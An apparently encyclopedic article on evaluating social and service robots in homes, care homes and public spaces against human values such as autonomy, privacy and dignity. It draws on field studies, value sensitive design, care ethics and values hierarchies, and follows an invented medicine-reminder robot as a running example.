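# Field evaluation of social and service robots against human-centred values

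## Robots among people, and why they are tested in the field

Field evaluation of social and service robots is the study of these robots in the places where people would use them, such as homes, care homes, hospitals, shops and streets. It is part of human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots deal with one another. Evaluating a robot against human-centred values means judging whether it supports what matters to the people it affects, including their autonomy, privacy, safety, dignity and contact with others, as well as whether it runs without faults.

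A home care robot named Robbie works in an apartment in Durham, New Hampshire. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes Brian Marquis and his wife Brenda, both 59, who live there. Brian has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a car crash in 2012. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. The couple could not find enough home care staff, so she wrote to Momotaz Begum, a computer scientist at the nearby University of New Hampshire, to ask about robotic dogs. They instead got a wheeled robot that some people have compared to a coat rack.

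Robbie is a Stretch 4, a model that the Californian company Hello Robot launched in May 2026 for nearly $30,000. It waits at a charging station between the kitchen and the bedroom and rolls out several times a day. It asks Brian whether he wants to exercise and, if he says yes, plays a workout video on the screen that otherwise shows its face. It prompts him to eat lunch, drink water and take his medicine. It reminds him to wash only after he has gone into the bathroom. The robot uses its own cameras and sensors, and others around the home, to work out where it is and who is in the room.

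Brian and his wife, Brenda, both speak of freedom. Brian had been forgetting to wash his face and armpits, and said the robot "just really kind of set me free almost". Brenda can now leave him with it while she buys groceries or plays mahjong. But the same functions affect other values. Cameras that can find Brian can also record a private home. While Brenda is out, his safety partly depends on a machine, and he spends more time without her. A reminder to wash may protect or injure his dignity, depending on how and when the robot gives it. The couple's words are good evidence that the robot has changed their days, but they come from one household in a news story, with nothing to compare them against.

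### The basic terms

A *social robot* is a physical robot built to interact with people through speech, gesture or other social signals. A *service robot* does useful tasks for people outside industrial production, such as fetching, guiding or delivering. One machine can be both. Most of what Robbie does for Brian is social, but the usual version of the Stretch 4 also has a telescoping gripper that can fetch a bottle of water and hold it while someone drinks through a straw. In *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019) defined a narrower class of robots that work mainly by social means and don't need to do physical tasks. They asked when such a robot is worth having instead of a simpler and cheaper character on a screen. Evaluators face the same question with a robot that mostly gives reminders.

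A *value* is something people have reason to hold important in life, such as autonomy or privacy. What people say they want is evidence of their values, but not proof. Begum's laboratory asked focus groups of older adults in memory care units what kind of robot they would like as a companion at home. Many preferred designs that resembled pets, and a common response to Stretch was that it looked like a coat hanger. Begum told O'Brien that the team learned over time that "the look doesn't matter". This is a developer's judgement of their own project, but it is a good reason not to treat people's first reactions as final.

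People who interact with a robot are its *direct stakeholders*. *Indirect stakeholders* do not interact with the robot but are still affected by it. Brian and Brenda are direct stakeholders in Robbie. A visitor recorded by the cameras would be an indirect stakeholder, as would a home care aide whose working hours were cut because a robot had taken over the reminders.

*Value sensitive design* is a method that takes account of human values throughout the design of a technology. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began to develop it at the University of Washington in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Designers move back and forth among three kinds of investigation. In conceptual investigation, they identify the stakeholders, the values the technology affects and where those values may conflict. In empirical investigation, they study the people themselves, for instance through interviews, observation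 or experiments. In technical investigation, they examine how particular features help or hinder a value, and they build alternatives. The New Hampshire project can illustrate all three, whether or not its team would use the term. Recognising that monitoring a person for safety may reduce their privacy is conceptual, and learning that some families dislike video cameras at home is empirical. The search for a substitute is technical. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) reported that the team was exploring wearable devices for those families.

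### Laboratory, field and hidden operator

In a *laboratory study*, researchers bring people into a controlled setting. They choose the task, decide who else is in the room and can repeat the same events for every participant. A *field study* takes place where the robot would be used, with the people who live, work or pass there. A *field experiment* is a field study in which researchers deliberately vary something, such as the robot's behaviour or its presence, and compare the results. The New Hampshire team began with field studies of five families, each lasting about six months, and planned to follow them with a larger randomised controlled trial, which would be a field experiment.

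Researchers who leave the laboratory give up control and gain *ecological validity*, the degree to which a result holds in ordinary life. *VID2REAL HRI* (Hauser, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes this trade-off. In online studies, people watch videos of a robot. Everyone sees the same thing, recruitment is fast, and large samples give high statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real effect. Real-world studies can use sensors and direct observation and can follow people over time, but they take a lot of labour, their samples are often small, and it is hard to tell which of many circumstances produced a result. Laboratory studies fall between the two, with a real robot in an artificial situation.

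Cheaper methods, such as online video studies, sometimes give the right answer. Hauser and colleagues filmed a four-legged robot that needed a passer-by to push a button and open a door. In one version the robot only waited. In others it asked aloud, turned its head towards the person and then the door, or did both. To measure willingness to help, the researchers asked 385 online participants to rate, on a five-point scale, how closely the person in the video acted as they would have. The average rose from 3.4 when the robot only waited to 4.3 when it asked aloud and 4.4 when it asked and turned its head. The researchers then tried two of the versions on 26 people in the real setting, and the findings held. The case suited video because the encounter was brief, involved a single request, and took place where the researchers had filmed. A video is unlikely to show what six months of living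 with Robbie would.

Researchers can run a field study before a robot is finished. In a *Wizard of Oz* study, a hidden person operates the robot while the people who meet it believe it acts on its own. Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024), in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, used this method with two rolling trash barrels on plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn, for about 20 hours over the summers of 2022 and 2023. Two researchers steered the barrels with the smallest gamepads they could find, and another interviewed people after they had interacted with the robots. When one barrel got stuck, the operators used the other to push it free, which kept up the appearance of autonomy.

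The method lets researchers learn how people respond to a behaviour before anyone has programmed it. It cannot show that a robot could manage the behaviour alone, because the tact and timing may be the operator's. It also comes close to deception, as Bu and colleagues acknowledged. Bystanders sometimes talked about the robots with the operators, who could not lie but would have spoiled the study by revealing their role. After consulting their university's ethics office, the researchers decided to say that the robots were part of a university study and offer to answer questions later.

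Even with people controlling the robots, testing in the plazas revealed faults that the team had missed during preparation. The team had mounted the drive wheels at the centre of each barrel so that it could spin on the spot. Outdoors, small stones under the front and back casters lifted the drive wheels, and the barrel got stuck. To fix this, the team rearranged the electronics and drilled new holes in the chassis. Bu and colleagues concluded that researchers should take even cardboard prototypes outside early.

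### How the research moved into the field

Much early work on human-robot interaction relied on controlled laboratory experiments. Sabanovic, Michalowski and Simmons (2006), in *Robots in the Wild*, argued that this practice hid designers' mistakes from them. The people who built a robot usually also judged it, using the same ideas about social behaviour they had used to design it. They also helped the robot with hints and adjustments that a stranger would not know to give.

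To test their argument, the researchers filmed two robots among untrained people. GRACE roamed a conference in 2005, asking participants for directions to a team member in a pink hat. The Roboceptionist, a stationary robot with a face on a screen, answered typed questions at the entrance to a building at Carnegie Mellon University. Both were designed to deal with one person at a time, but 53% of GRACE's 171 touch-screen interactions and 46% of 120 interactions with the Roboceptionist involved more than one person. Responses to GRACE also varied by location. People at a crowded reception mostly responded when it approached, whereas people in a hallway were as likely to turn away as to engage.

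The most useful finding for evaluators is that the Roboceptionist's own records overstated its use almost fourfold. Over two days, its software registered 772 people as interacting with it, judging by where they stood. Observers who coded the video counted 195.

Other researchers made the same case over the following years. Long-term studies came to last months. For *Robots in the Wild: Understanding Long-term Use*, researchers gave Roomba vacuum cleaners to 30 households and made 149 home visits over six months. Cass, Striegnitz and colleagues, in *Exposing real-world challenges using HRI in the wild*, drew on a 2018 experiment in which a robot sought help from passers-by, and argued that the difficulties it met would be hard to anticipate or simulate in a laboratory. Also in 2018, Jung and Hinds called for field studies of how robots affect the way people interact with one another, and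 *Studying Drink-Serving Service Robots in the Real World* responds to that call. Blond (2019), in *Studying robots outside the lab*, also argued for field research, drawing on two years of ethnography (close observation of daily life) around a South Korean robot in Danish elderly care.

By 2024 the field's flagship conference had adopted the theme "HRI in the real world", but Bu and colleagues still found relatively few long-term studies in shared public spaces. They attributed this partly to the time and resources such studies require.

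### When the field result differs

In *Robot Presence and Human Honesty* (2015), Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues showed participants two groups of dots for 1.25 seconds and asked which group was larger. For part of the session, pay depended on which side participants chose, not on whether they were right, so a false answer could earn ten cents instead of one. Some participants worked alone, some with a person in the room, and some with a robotic head that moved, spoke and periodically turned towards them. People cheated in all three conditions, but they cheated less in company, and the robot reduced cheating as much as the person did.

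A year later, in *Let's Be Honest*, Forlizzi, Saensukopa and colleagues tested whether this held outside the lab. They put a tray of sweets in a university commons with a sign that read "Reserved". They ran three sessions with the tray unattended, three with a person seated beside it, and three with a robot standing beside it.

| Beside the tray | Passed within two metres | Looked | Took a snack |
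|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 308 | 106 | 9 |
| A person | 210 | 95 | 2 |
| A robot | 303 | 219 | 15 |

The robot drew far more attention than the person but deterred hardly anyone. Among those who looked, 8% took something when nobody was there, 7% in front of the robot, and 2% in front of the person. One student reasoned, "It's not listening. It's a robot, we could take a cookie." Some passers-by thought the robot was monitoring them and took something anyway, and one student had a friend turn it around first.

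This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Only 26 people took anything, so Forlizzi and colleagues reported counts without statistical tests. Thirteen of the 15 snacks taken beside the robot disappeared in a single session, and some people took one after watching somebody else do so, so one bold visitor could have shifted the total. The two experiments also differed in more than location. The laboratory robot spoke and regularly faced a participant who was otherwise alone, while the robot in the commons was silent, looked around at random and stood among groups of friends. The field experiment therefore does not refute the laboratory result, but it does remove the grounds for expecting a robot to keep people honest in a lobby just because one did so in a quiet room.

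### Does it work, do people accept it, does it serve them?

People waved at the robot in the commons, photographed it and talked to it, and a team that measured only their interest would have called the trial a success. Whether a robot works, whether people accept it and whether it serves what matters to them are separate questions that need separate evidence. A robot works if it does its task reliably, which researchers can check by counting completed tasks and errors. People accept it if they are willing to have it around and use it. It serves what matters to them if their lives go better, or at least no worse, in the ways they have reason to care about.

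In *Becoming Real* (2017), the anthropologist Veling proposed an evaluation in three separate stages. Experts would first measure the robot's functions, such as navigation and perception. Researchers would then observe and interview its users, and finally everyone involved would meet with legal experts and citizens to consider the wider social effects. Veling had not yet tried the scheme. Its last stage is mainly about future effects, but a robot can harm someone's privacy or independence on its first day. Veling also pointed out that evaluations based only on questionnaires rest on the assumption that a social robot performs well if its users are satisfied.

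A case from the New Hampshire project shows why that assumption is risky. One participant was interested in a daily reminder to put on suitable shoes before a walk, but later found it too intrusive. Jing Wang, the team's specialist in ethics, explained to Sanborn that the participant knew he could manage by himself, and the reminder had begun to affect his sense of independence. His complaint was not about a malfunction, and an interview in the first week might well have recorded his approval.

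People can also remain satisfied with a robot while losing something they value. In an invented example, a robot reminds an older woman at home to take her medicine at eight every morning. It never fails, and she tells the researchers that she likes it. Before the robot came, her son telephoned at eight to remind her. He no longer does, so she has lost a daily conversation with him. That loss would not appear in the researchers' data unless they had asked beforehand who else took part in her mornings.

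## Finding out whose values a robot touches

Before a trial begins, researchers need to know whom the robot will affect and what those people stand to gain or lose. They usually list the stakeholders and choose a published list of values to start from. They then ask people about the robot's specific tasks, sort the answers by value, and finally add any values the list missed.

### Listing the people affected

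In the invented example of the medicine robot, the older woman is a direct stakeholder. Her son would be one too if he set the reminder times. If he never used the robot, he would still be an indirect stakeholder, because it replaced his morning call. A nurse who reads the robot's record of doses is also a stakeholder, and so is a neighbour whose voice the microphone picks up. One way to find such people is to go through how the job is done now, without the robot, and ask who takes part, who hears about it afterwards and who steps in when it goes wrong.

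Whose values a robot touches depends on where it is used. According to the review *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026), families often install and repair the technology in private homes, whereas in care facilities many functions reach residents only through staff. Older adults are usually the intended beneficiaries but not always the main users. Staff may welcome automation that saves time, while families may care more about human contact.

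People who will never use the robot can also widen the inquiry. For *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) held workshops on robots that coach people in mental wellbeing. The 22 participants were visitors to a science festival, women at a computer science conference and researchers in the history and philosophy of science, all groups with little say in robotics. Each filled in a worksheet on six ethical issues, including physical safety and data security. The researchers drew four questions from the answers, including who owns the robot and its data, and why anyone should use a robot for this at all. The first of these adds the owner and the manufacturer to the list of people to consider, and the second keeps open the option of having no robot.

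### Starting from a published list

Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, compiled a list for this purpose and turned it into a web tool, the HRI Value Compass. They searched four databases for papers from 2006 to 2023 that discussed values and social robots in healthcare, education or the home. They screened the 734 matching records, kept 43 papers, and grouped 235 relevant passages from them into 24 topics under nine values.

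They then recruited six experts in ethics and the philosophy of technology for two online focus groups. The experts first looked for values in four fictional scenarios without seeing the list, so that it would not influence them, and then criticised the list. In response, Abbo and colleagues replaced honour with dignity and equality with equity, and made agency a value separate from autonomy. They ended with eight values and 26 topics, and marked each topic as a benefit or a concern.

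| Value | Meaning in the Compass | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Physical freedom to act on one's own beliefs, with real options | Independence, dependence on the robot, control |
| Autonomy | Freedom to think and decide without outside influence | Emotional attachment, manipulation |
| Connectedness | Company and contact with other people | Companionship, bringing people together, replacing human contact |
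| Privacy | Knowing what the robot observes and records, and having a say in it | Access to data, bystanders' consent, intimacy, profiling, transparency |
| Equity | Treating people according to their circumstances, so that outcomes are equal | Fairness, bias, exclusion, accountability |
| Dignity | The respect owed to every person, and a person's self-image | Deception, degradation, disclosing that the robot is a machine |
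| Virtue | The robot's long-term influence on how people behave | Setting a good example, encouraging unkindness |
| Welfare | Physical and mental good | Education, freedom from judgement, safety, wellbeing |

Listing benefits and concerns side by side is useful because one function can produce both. Under connectedness, the experts mentioned that families might feel less need to check on an older relative who has a robot for company. Reading that entry would have given an evaluator of the invented medicine robot a reason to ask about telephone calls.

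The list also has gaps that come from the literature. All the reviewed papers came from authors in North America and Western Europe, and 24 of the 43 dealt with healthcare. Abbo and colleagues left out service robots, so the list probably lacks some values relevant to a delivery robot on a pavement. Welfare has no topics marked as concerns, because the papers mostly said that robots should be safe and seldom described how they might do harm. The focus groups included no patients, pupils or older people.

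In a pilot test, 20 students and researchers with experience in human-robot interaction each applied the Compass to two of the same fictional scenarios, which took 70 minutes on average. They gave 4.1 out of 5 to the statement that it made them think about parts of a scenario they had not considered, but only 2.9 to whether they would use it in their own studies. They gave it a usability score of 68 out of 100, about average for digital tools, and found the work mentally demanding. Another 26 recruits did not finish. Participants felt the Compass helped them, but nobody did the exercise without it for comparison, so the pilot does not show whether it helped them find more values.

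### Asking about one task at a time

Almost everyone is in favour of privacy, but people disagree about whether a robot may open a bedroom door. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, organised their interviews around questions of this kind. They studied plans for a robot that would bring residents of a Swiss nursing home to therapy on time and save staff some work. They divided the job into six tasks: receiving the assignment, finding the resident, reminding them of the appointment, guiding them to the therapy room, keeping in contact with them on the way, and handing them over at the door.

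The researchers identified residents, caregivers and therapists as direct stakeholders, and relatives and other people in the home as indirect ones. They recruited 23 people: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, the interviewer first asked open questions about what mattered in each task, both as staff perform it now and as the robot might. The interviewer then presented 14 cards, each with the name and definition of a value, and the interviewee picked the three most important for each task and explained why. Showing the cards second let people answer in their own words first. Zhong and Schmiedel had taken the values from four earlier lists, merging near-duplicates and dropping those that did not fit the case, such as environmental sustainability.

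The researchers also held two 90-minute focus groups. In one, care staff, therapists and a bystander discussed benefits and difficulties. In the other, three residents, accompanied by a caregiver, watched a real robot demonstrate possible interactions and said what they preferred.

To analyse the transcripts, one researcher labelled words and passages with 315 short codes, which the team merged into 104. A second team member independently assigned values to the original 315, and the two settled disagreements by discussion. When a passage fitted none of the cards, they named a new value. For example, some interviewees had picked "curiosity" to explain why the robot should chat about a resident's past. The researchers thought this also expressed a wish for attention to each person's needs and preferences, which they called individuality. They added care, collaboration, efficiency, enjoyment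 and perceived control in the same way. A bystander contributed humour and a caregiver contributed mindfulness, which brought the total to 22.

People mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. They rarely mentioned mindfulness or enjoyment, and mentioned humour least. Individuality came second even though none of the cards listed it, which is a strong argument for asking open questions as well as showing people a list.

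These counts are a poor guide to importance, however. Autonomy ranked low, and Zhong and Schmiedel suggested that this was because it came up mainly when a resident refused therapy, while safety was relevant throughout the job. Yet when interviewees discussed refusal, every group agreed that the resident's decision should stand, so an evaluator who dropped autonomy because of its low count would miss a value that all the groups put first in that situation.

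The explanations also showed that people used the same word for different things. Residents associated respect with being free to make their own decisions. Two relatives thought a respectful robot should be polite but have some authority, because residents might not follow it otherwise. On privacy, one resident was content for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to wait for permission. A researcher who had collected only the chosen cards would have counted these people as agreeing. Such details can also be used to build a values hierarchy, a chart that leads from a value to concrete design requirements. Zhong and Schmiedel suggested this as a next step.

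### Where the groups disagreed

The groups differed most over what the robot should do when a resident says no. Caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders all wanted it to encourage a reluctant resident before giving up, because therapy is good for them, but the residents did not ask for this. Zhong and Schmiedel described this as a tension between autonomy and care. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide", and everyone accepted that persuasion had to stop at some point, which eased the tension.

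Autonomy and safety conflicted over how residents should return to their rooms. Residents wanted to choose which of the robot's services they used, and some preferred to go back alone. Caregivers objected that certain residents cannot judge the danger, may fall, and may be hard to find afterwards. One said that safety comes first in such a case. The groups had agreed about refusing therapy, but they did not agree about this. The caregivers also had an interest of their own, because looking for a missing resident leaves them less time for the others.

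The third tension was between privacy and individuality. All groups wanted the robot to hold personal conversations during the walk, and residents seemed willing to let it know about their hobbies and former jobs. But all three relatives opposed giving it information about the family. Some caregivers also thought that family and health were unsuitable subjects for a hallway, and one therapist did not want the robot to have any health information. A bystander and a relative proposed that it pick up topics from the conversation rather than from a file. The relatives would hardly ever talk to this robot, but without their input the researchers might have assumed that residents were free to share family stories.

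Zhong and Schmiedel saw signs of a further conflict that the interviewees had not described as one. Caregivers agreed that what a resident tells the robot should remain confidential, but they wanted it to report the resident's physical and mental condition. One resident chose the trust card because they expected the robot to keep a confidence. The researchers proposed ways to ease all four conflicts, such as having the robot ask for consent before it reports.

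### Starting from a theory of care

Zhong and Schmiedel drew much of their list from what people said, whereas *care-centred value sensitive design* starts from a theory of good care. The robot ethicist van Wynsberghe developed it for healthcare robots and in 2016 extended it to service robots outside healthcare. Critics had objected that value sensitive design gives no moral grounds for choosing its values. She took those grounds from care ethics, a tradition that considers relationships, roles and responsibilities before weighing duties and consequences.

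Van Wynsberghe's four values come from the care ethicist Joan Tronto, who divided care into stages. Somebody notices a need, which takes attentiveness. Somebody accepts responsibility for meeting it, and somebody does the work, which takes competence. Finally, the caregiver learns how the other person has received the care. Tronto called the quality needed for this responsiveness. *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023) explains that van Wynsberghe called it reciprocity to emphasise that care runs in both directions.

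KIVI's slide set *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design* gives the procedure in three steps. The evaluator describes the current practice and how the four values appear in it, then the robot and its capabilities, and then the practice with the robot included. In the invented example, when the son phoned about the medicine, he could also hear whether his mother sounded unwell, and she could tell him if she was. The robot reminds her more reliably than he did, but comparing the two mornings shows that attentiveness and reciprocity have been lost, even though no one has complained.

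Van Wynsberghe restricted the approach to practices that meet two conditions. First, the practice must respond to a need, which is something a person cannot survive or be well without. People need water but only want beer, so a bartending robot does not qualify. Second, the giver and the receiver must interact intentionally. A milking robot meets this condition because the cow walks up to it to get relief, but a window-washing robot does not. A robot that enters a practice of care may leave the exchange between giver and receiver unchanged, improve it, damage or abolish it, or become a partner in it.

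The second condition, reciprocity, is difficult to apply in some cases. Van Wynsberghe accepted that infants and people in a coma deserve care but cannot take part in such an exchange at that moment. If evaluators applied the condition strictly, they could not use the method for some of the people least able to speak for themselves, including some with advanced dementia. It seems better to look for reciprocity without requiring it.

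Researchers have cited the approach more than they have used it. When Vetter, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues wrote *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024), they knew of no earlier empirical study that had followed it, and Landuyt was still working out how to apply it in robotics in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (2026). Vetter and colleagues used the approach to decide what to look at, such as the setting, the actors and the practice, but did not set the values in advance. They accompanied seven Austrian care workers for four to eight hours each, interviewed six, and held three workshops in which a care worker and a care home resident used cards to discuss good care.

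Some findings fitted Tronto's scheme well. Workers read facial expressions to learn what residents with dementia wanted, and found it satisfying to see that their care had helped. Other findings had no obvious place among the four values. Workers said they could care well only if they looked after their own health and energy. Trust grew out of routines, such as the same worker coming at the same hour, and one client would let only one worker dress her wound. A robot that took over the pleasant parts of a shift and left the heavy lifting could deprive workers of the thanks that keep them in the job. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* similarly extends the care-centred approach to the emotional work of caring and its exploitation.

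The theory and the interviews therefore help identify different concerns. Care ethics directs attention to needs that nobody has voiced and to exchanges that people take for granted. But privacy is not one of its four values, so an evaluator who relied on them alone could easily have missed the Swiss relatives' objection to sharing family information. Open interviews revealed that objection, along with the values of calmness and efficiency, but they depend on what people think to mention. There is little reason to choose only one approach, since the same observations and interviews can also inform the care-centred description of the practice before and after the robot is introduced.

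### How far to trust the answers

Most people in these studies judged a robot they had only imagined, and meeting one can change their minds. In *Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (2026), disabled students answered the same questions before and after interacting with a social robot. Afterwards they rated it less useful to them and felt more apprehensive about it, but their views on whether such a robot was a good idea did not change significantly. *Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence* (2026) describes shifts in both directions among people learning about healthcare robots. Some became more hopeful after seeing where staff could have used help, while one who had come in "imagining robots doing everything" lost some enthusiasm. Yuan and colleagues thought that older adults and caregivers might not fully understand a robot's effects until they saw one in use.

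This objection is serious when interviews are used as forecasts, but weaker when they are used to find values. *Beyond Companionship* (2025) reports interviews with six people about a robotic pet that existed only as a concept. It says that anticipated use can reveal values and expectations, but does not predict whether people will adopt the robot or what it will mean to them later. The paper proposes home trials of several weeks with both of the people the pet is meant to connect. Zhong and Schmiedel reduced the problem by asking about current care, which their interviewees knew at first hand, and by showing some residents a real robot.

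Knowing the work also helps people foresee some of a robot's effects. Caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) expected that learning to operate robots and fitting them into daily routines would use up part of the time saved. A review by Yuan and colleagues supports this expectation. They examined 18 studies of humanoid robots used in residential aged care and found that the robots could place extra burdens on caregivers. Researchers can treat answers from the first interviews as hypotheses and repeat the questions once people have lived with the robot.

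The choice of participants is harder to correct. Zhong and Schmiedel spoke to 13 caregivers and therapists but only five residents. Vetter and colleagues included seven care workers and three residents. The home's staff had helped select those residents, none of whom had moderate or severe dementia, and the researchers acknowledged that their themes mainly express the workers' view. Residents in both studies discussed the subject with a care worker present, which may have discouraged them from criticising the care they depended on.

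*Value Elicitation for a Socially Assistive Robot Addressing Social Anxiety* (Poprcova, Lefter and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that did not include the robot's intended users. Eight participants, mainly academic researchers in mental health technology, discussed a robot that would help a socially anxious doctoral student practise conversations. They gave high importance to effectiveness and building skills, and low importance to shame and to the robot's value as an easy first step. Yet Poprcova and colleagues named stigma as a reason many people with social anxiety do not get support. People who had avoided treatment out of embarrassment might well have ranked these concerns differently.

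A small number of residents is less of a problem if researchers analyse each group separately. The purpose is to discover values, so one resident who insists on giving permission before the robot enters is enough to add that requirement to the list. If Zhong and Schmiedel had pooled all 23 opinions, the staff's views on persuasion would have outweighed the residents' and hidden the disagreement. Separate analysis can't make up for views that nobody collected, however. For residents who can't manage an interview, researchers have to rely on observation and on people who know them well. Even relatives are not fully reliable, since the Austrian care workers found that relatives' ideas often differed from what the client wanted.

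Even with a perfect sample, a last difficulty would remain, because what people consider important may differ from what is morally valuable (Van de Poel, 2024, *Design for values*). Some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race, gender or age, but that does not make discrimination a value that designers should serve. A nursing home could face this problem if a resident wanted the robot to serve certain neighbours last. Van de Poel concluded that researchers cannot simply accept stakeholders' values and should ask what reasons there are to pursue them. He proposed that the people involved examine these reasons together, rather than leaving the matter to designers or their clients, and that they remain open to values no stakeholder has mentioned. Such values can come from laws, professional codes or care ethics.

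Joint deliberation does not remove differences of power. Van de Poel noted that negotiated compromises may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect those of marginalised ones, and a resident arguing with the staff who wash and feed her is in a weak position. But asking for reasons is useful even in a single interview. One of the Swiss residents preferred to walk back alone so as not to "burden" the robot. If this is because the resident thinks the robot gets tired, the interviewer can correct the belief and ask again. If the resident still wants to walk alone, there is a stronger case for treating the wish as a matter of autonomy.

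## Turning a value into something a field study can observe

Interviews can establish that residents care about privacy and respect, but researchers cannot measure respect directly. Before a trial starts, they have to decide what a value requires of the robot in that setting, and what they would see if the robot met or failed that requirement. The usual tool for the first decision is the values hierarchy, a chart that Van de Poel proposed in 2013.

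### From value to norm to requirement

The chart has three levels, with a value at the top. The middle level contains norms, which express what respecting or pursuing the value means in a given context. The bottom level contains design requirements, which are specific enough to build and to check. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2018) recounts one of Van de Poel's examples, housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen.

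No step down this chart follows logically from the one above it. The meaning of welfare doesn't determine whether the figure should be 450 or 900 square centimetres, so someone can accept the value and reject the number. In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) specified privacy as informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have data erased, and then specified consent as an explicit opt-in. They warned that the same norms might be insufficient or irrelevant in another context. A hallway with a robot in it is such a context, because a visitor who walks past the robot's camera has no chance to opt in.

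Autonomy can also be turned into requirements in different ways. *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the European farming-technology project IoF2020, starts from the norm that a system should not steer its users' decisions. It suggests requiring the system to show every available option and set out the pros and cons. That may suit a farmer choosing between crops, but a robot that listed the pros and cons of each medication to a person with dementia would probably confuse them.

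Researchers can also read the chart upwards by asking what a requirement is for. This is often more practical in a field trial, because the robot already exists and its functions are already set. Aizenberg and van den Hoven, following Van de Poel, distinguish four answers. A requirement may be a means to the value, a goal that contributes to it, a condition that makes it possible, or the removal of an obstacle. The answer affects what a test can show. For example, large type on a settings screen removes an obstacle to autonomy, so confirming that the type is large does not show whether anyone makes more decisions for themselves.

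At the lecture that the Delft institute describes, Van de Poel suggested also using the chart to find where people actually disagree. The two Swiss residents who differed over whether a robot should knock and enter or wait for permission shared a value and disagreed only about a requirement. The residents and relatives who meant different things by respect disagreed much higher in the chart, and no adjustment to the robot's manners would have settled that. An audience member asked whether anyone who cares about hens should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said that his approach does not cover it. A hierarchy for a care robot has the same limit, since people usually draw it up after someone has decided to use a robot.

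### Three ideas of privacy and three different tests

The Delft institute criticised the three-level chart for leaving out a step. Before anyone can derive norms from a value, they have to choose a conception of it, an account of what the value is. Van de Poel (2024) describes three conceptions of privacy for personal information, and each would lead an evaluator to test something different.

If privacy is *secrecy*, information about a person is private when others do not know it. A health app built on this idea collects as little data as possible, stores it anonymously where it can, and deletes it after a time. An evaluator can then run a technical test of what the robot collects, keeps and sends. *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments* (2024) recorded network traffic for 14 days during which nobody touched the equipment or used its app. It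 captured about five million packets and was left with 4,010 after filtering out routine network traffic. An evaluator could do the same with a care robot to see whether it sends data when it is supposed to be idle.

If privacy is *control*, people must be able to decide what they share, with whom and for what purpose. The app then needs a screen where users can make and revise these choices. An older woman who freely lets her son see video of her kitchen keeps her privacy under this conception, though she gives up much of it under the previous one. The evaluator has to find out whether she understands what the robot records, whether she can tell it to stop, and whether it then does. A signed consent form is weak evidence of this. *Do Privacy Concerns About Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?* reports that most participants in an early study of Snackbot, a workplace robot, did not understand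 what kinds of data it collected. They confused what the robot sensed with what it inferred, and some did not realise that it could detect objects behind it.

The third conception, *contextual integrity*, comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this sense, information is private when its flow fits the norms of its context, so medical details may go to a doctor but not to an employer. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) lists five things that describe a flow: the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the condition under which it passes. In the invented example, the medicine robot (sender) might tell the son (recipient) that his mother (subject) missed a dose (type), if she has agreed (condition). Most people would judge the flow differently if the recipient were an insurer or if nobody had asked her, even though the fact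 shared is the same.

Researchers have to establish the norms they will compare the flows with before the trial. *What should a robot disclose about me?* (Dietrich, Krüger and Weisswange, 2023) offers one way to do this. Online participants read short descriptions of a robot that sought help for its owner, an older man, from a relative, a friend or someone he hardly knew, and chose how much the robot should reveal. Their choices depended on the kind of information and the relationship, and the expected benefit to the owner also seemed to matter, so a list of forbidden topics would be too crude. But a survey of opinions does not settle the norms either. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) cautions that users' preferences may fail to capture the collective and ethical side of privacy, and that laws do not always match the norms people live by.

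Contextual integrity seems the best fit for a home in which a son, a nurse and a neighbour are all connected with the robot. Control may deserve more weight in some uses. For example, the people interviewed for *Is it always watching?* (2025) wanted a robot that deals with children to ask permission each time it used a child's data. Evaluators can also run all three tests, as long as they report the results separately. If a robot sends very little data but gives people no control over it, a single privacy score would hide that lack of control.

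### The medicine robot, from autonomy to a failing result

In the invented example, the researchers take autonomy to mean that the woman makes her own decisions about her medicine, free from pressure. Their first norm is that the robot may remind her, but she decides. This norm has support from the Swiss nursing home, where every group that Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed accepted that residents make the final decision about therapy. From it, the researchers derive the requirement that the robot accept a refusal after one reminder and not bring up that dose again.

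The rule is only precise if the researchers define a refusal. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a case in which a resident puts off a reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that the medicine is still there. The robot could leave the matter alone, which favours autonomy but somewhat reduces the resident's wellbeing, or it could offer a further reminder, worded as a suggestion. Whether the further reminder breaks the rule depends on whether the acknowledgement was a refusal, a promise or a slip of memory. The researchers in the invented trial decide to count only a spoken "no" or a press of the "not today" button as a refusal, and to record silence separately.

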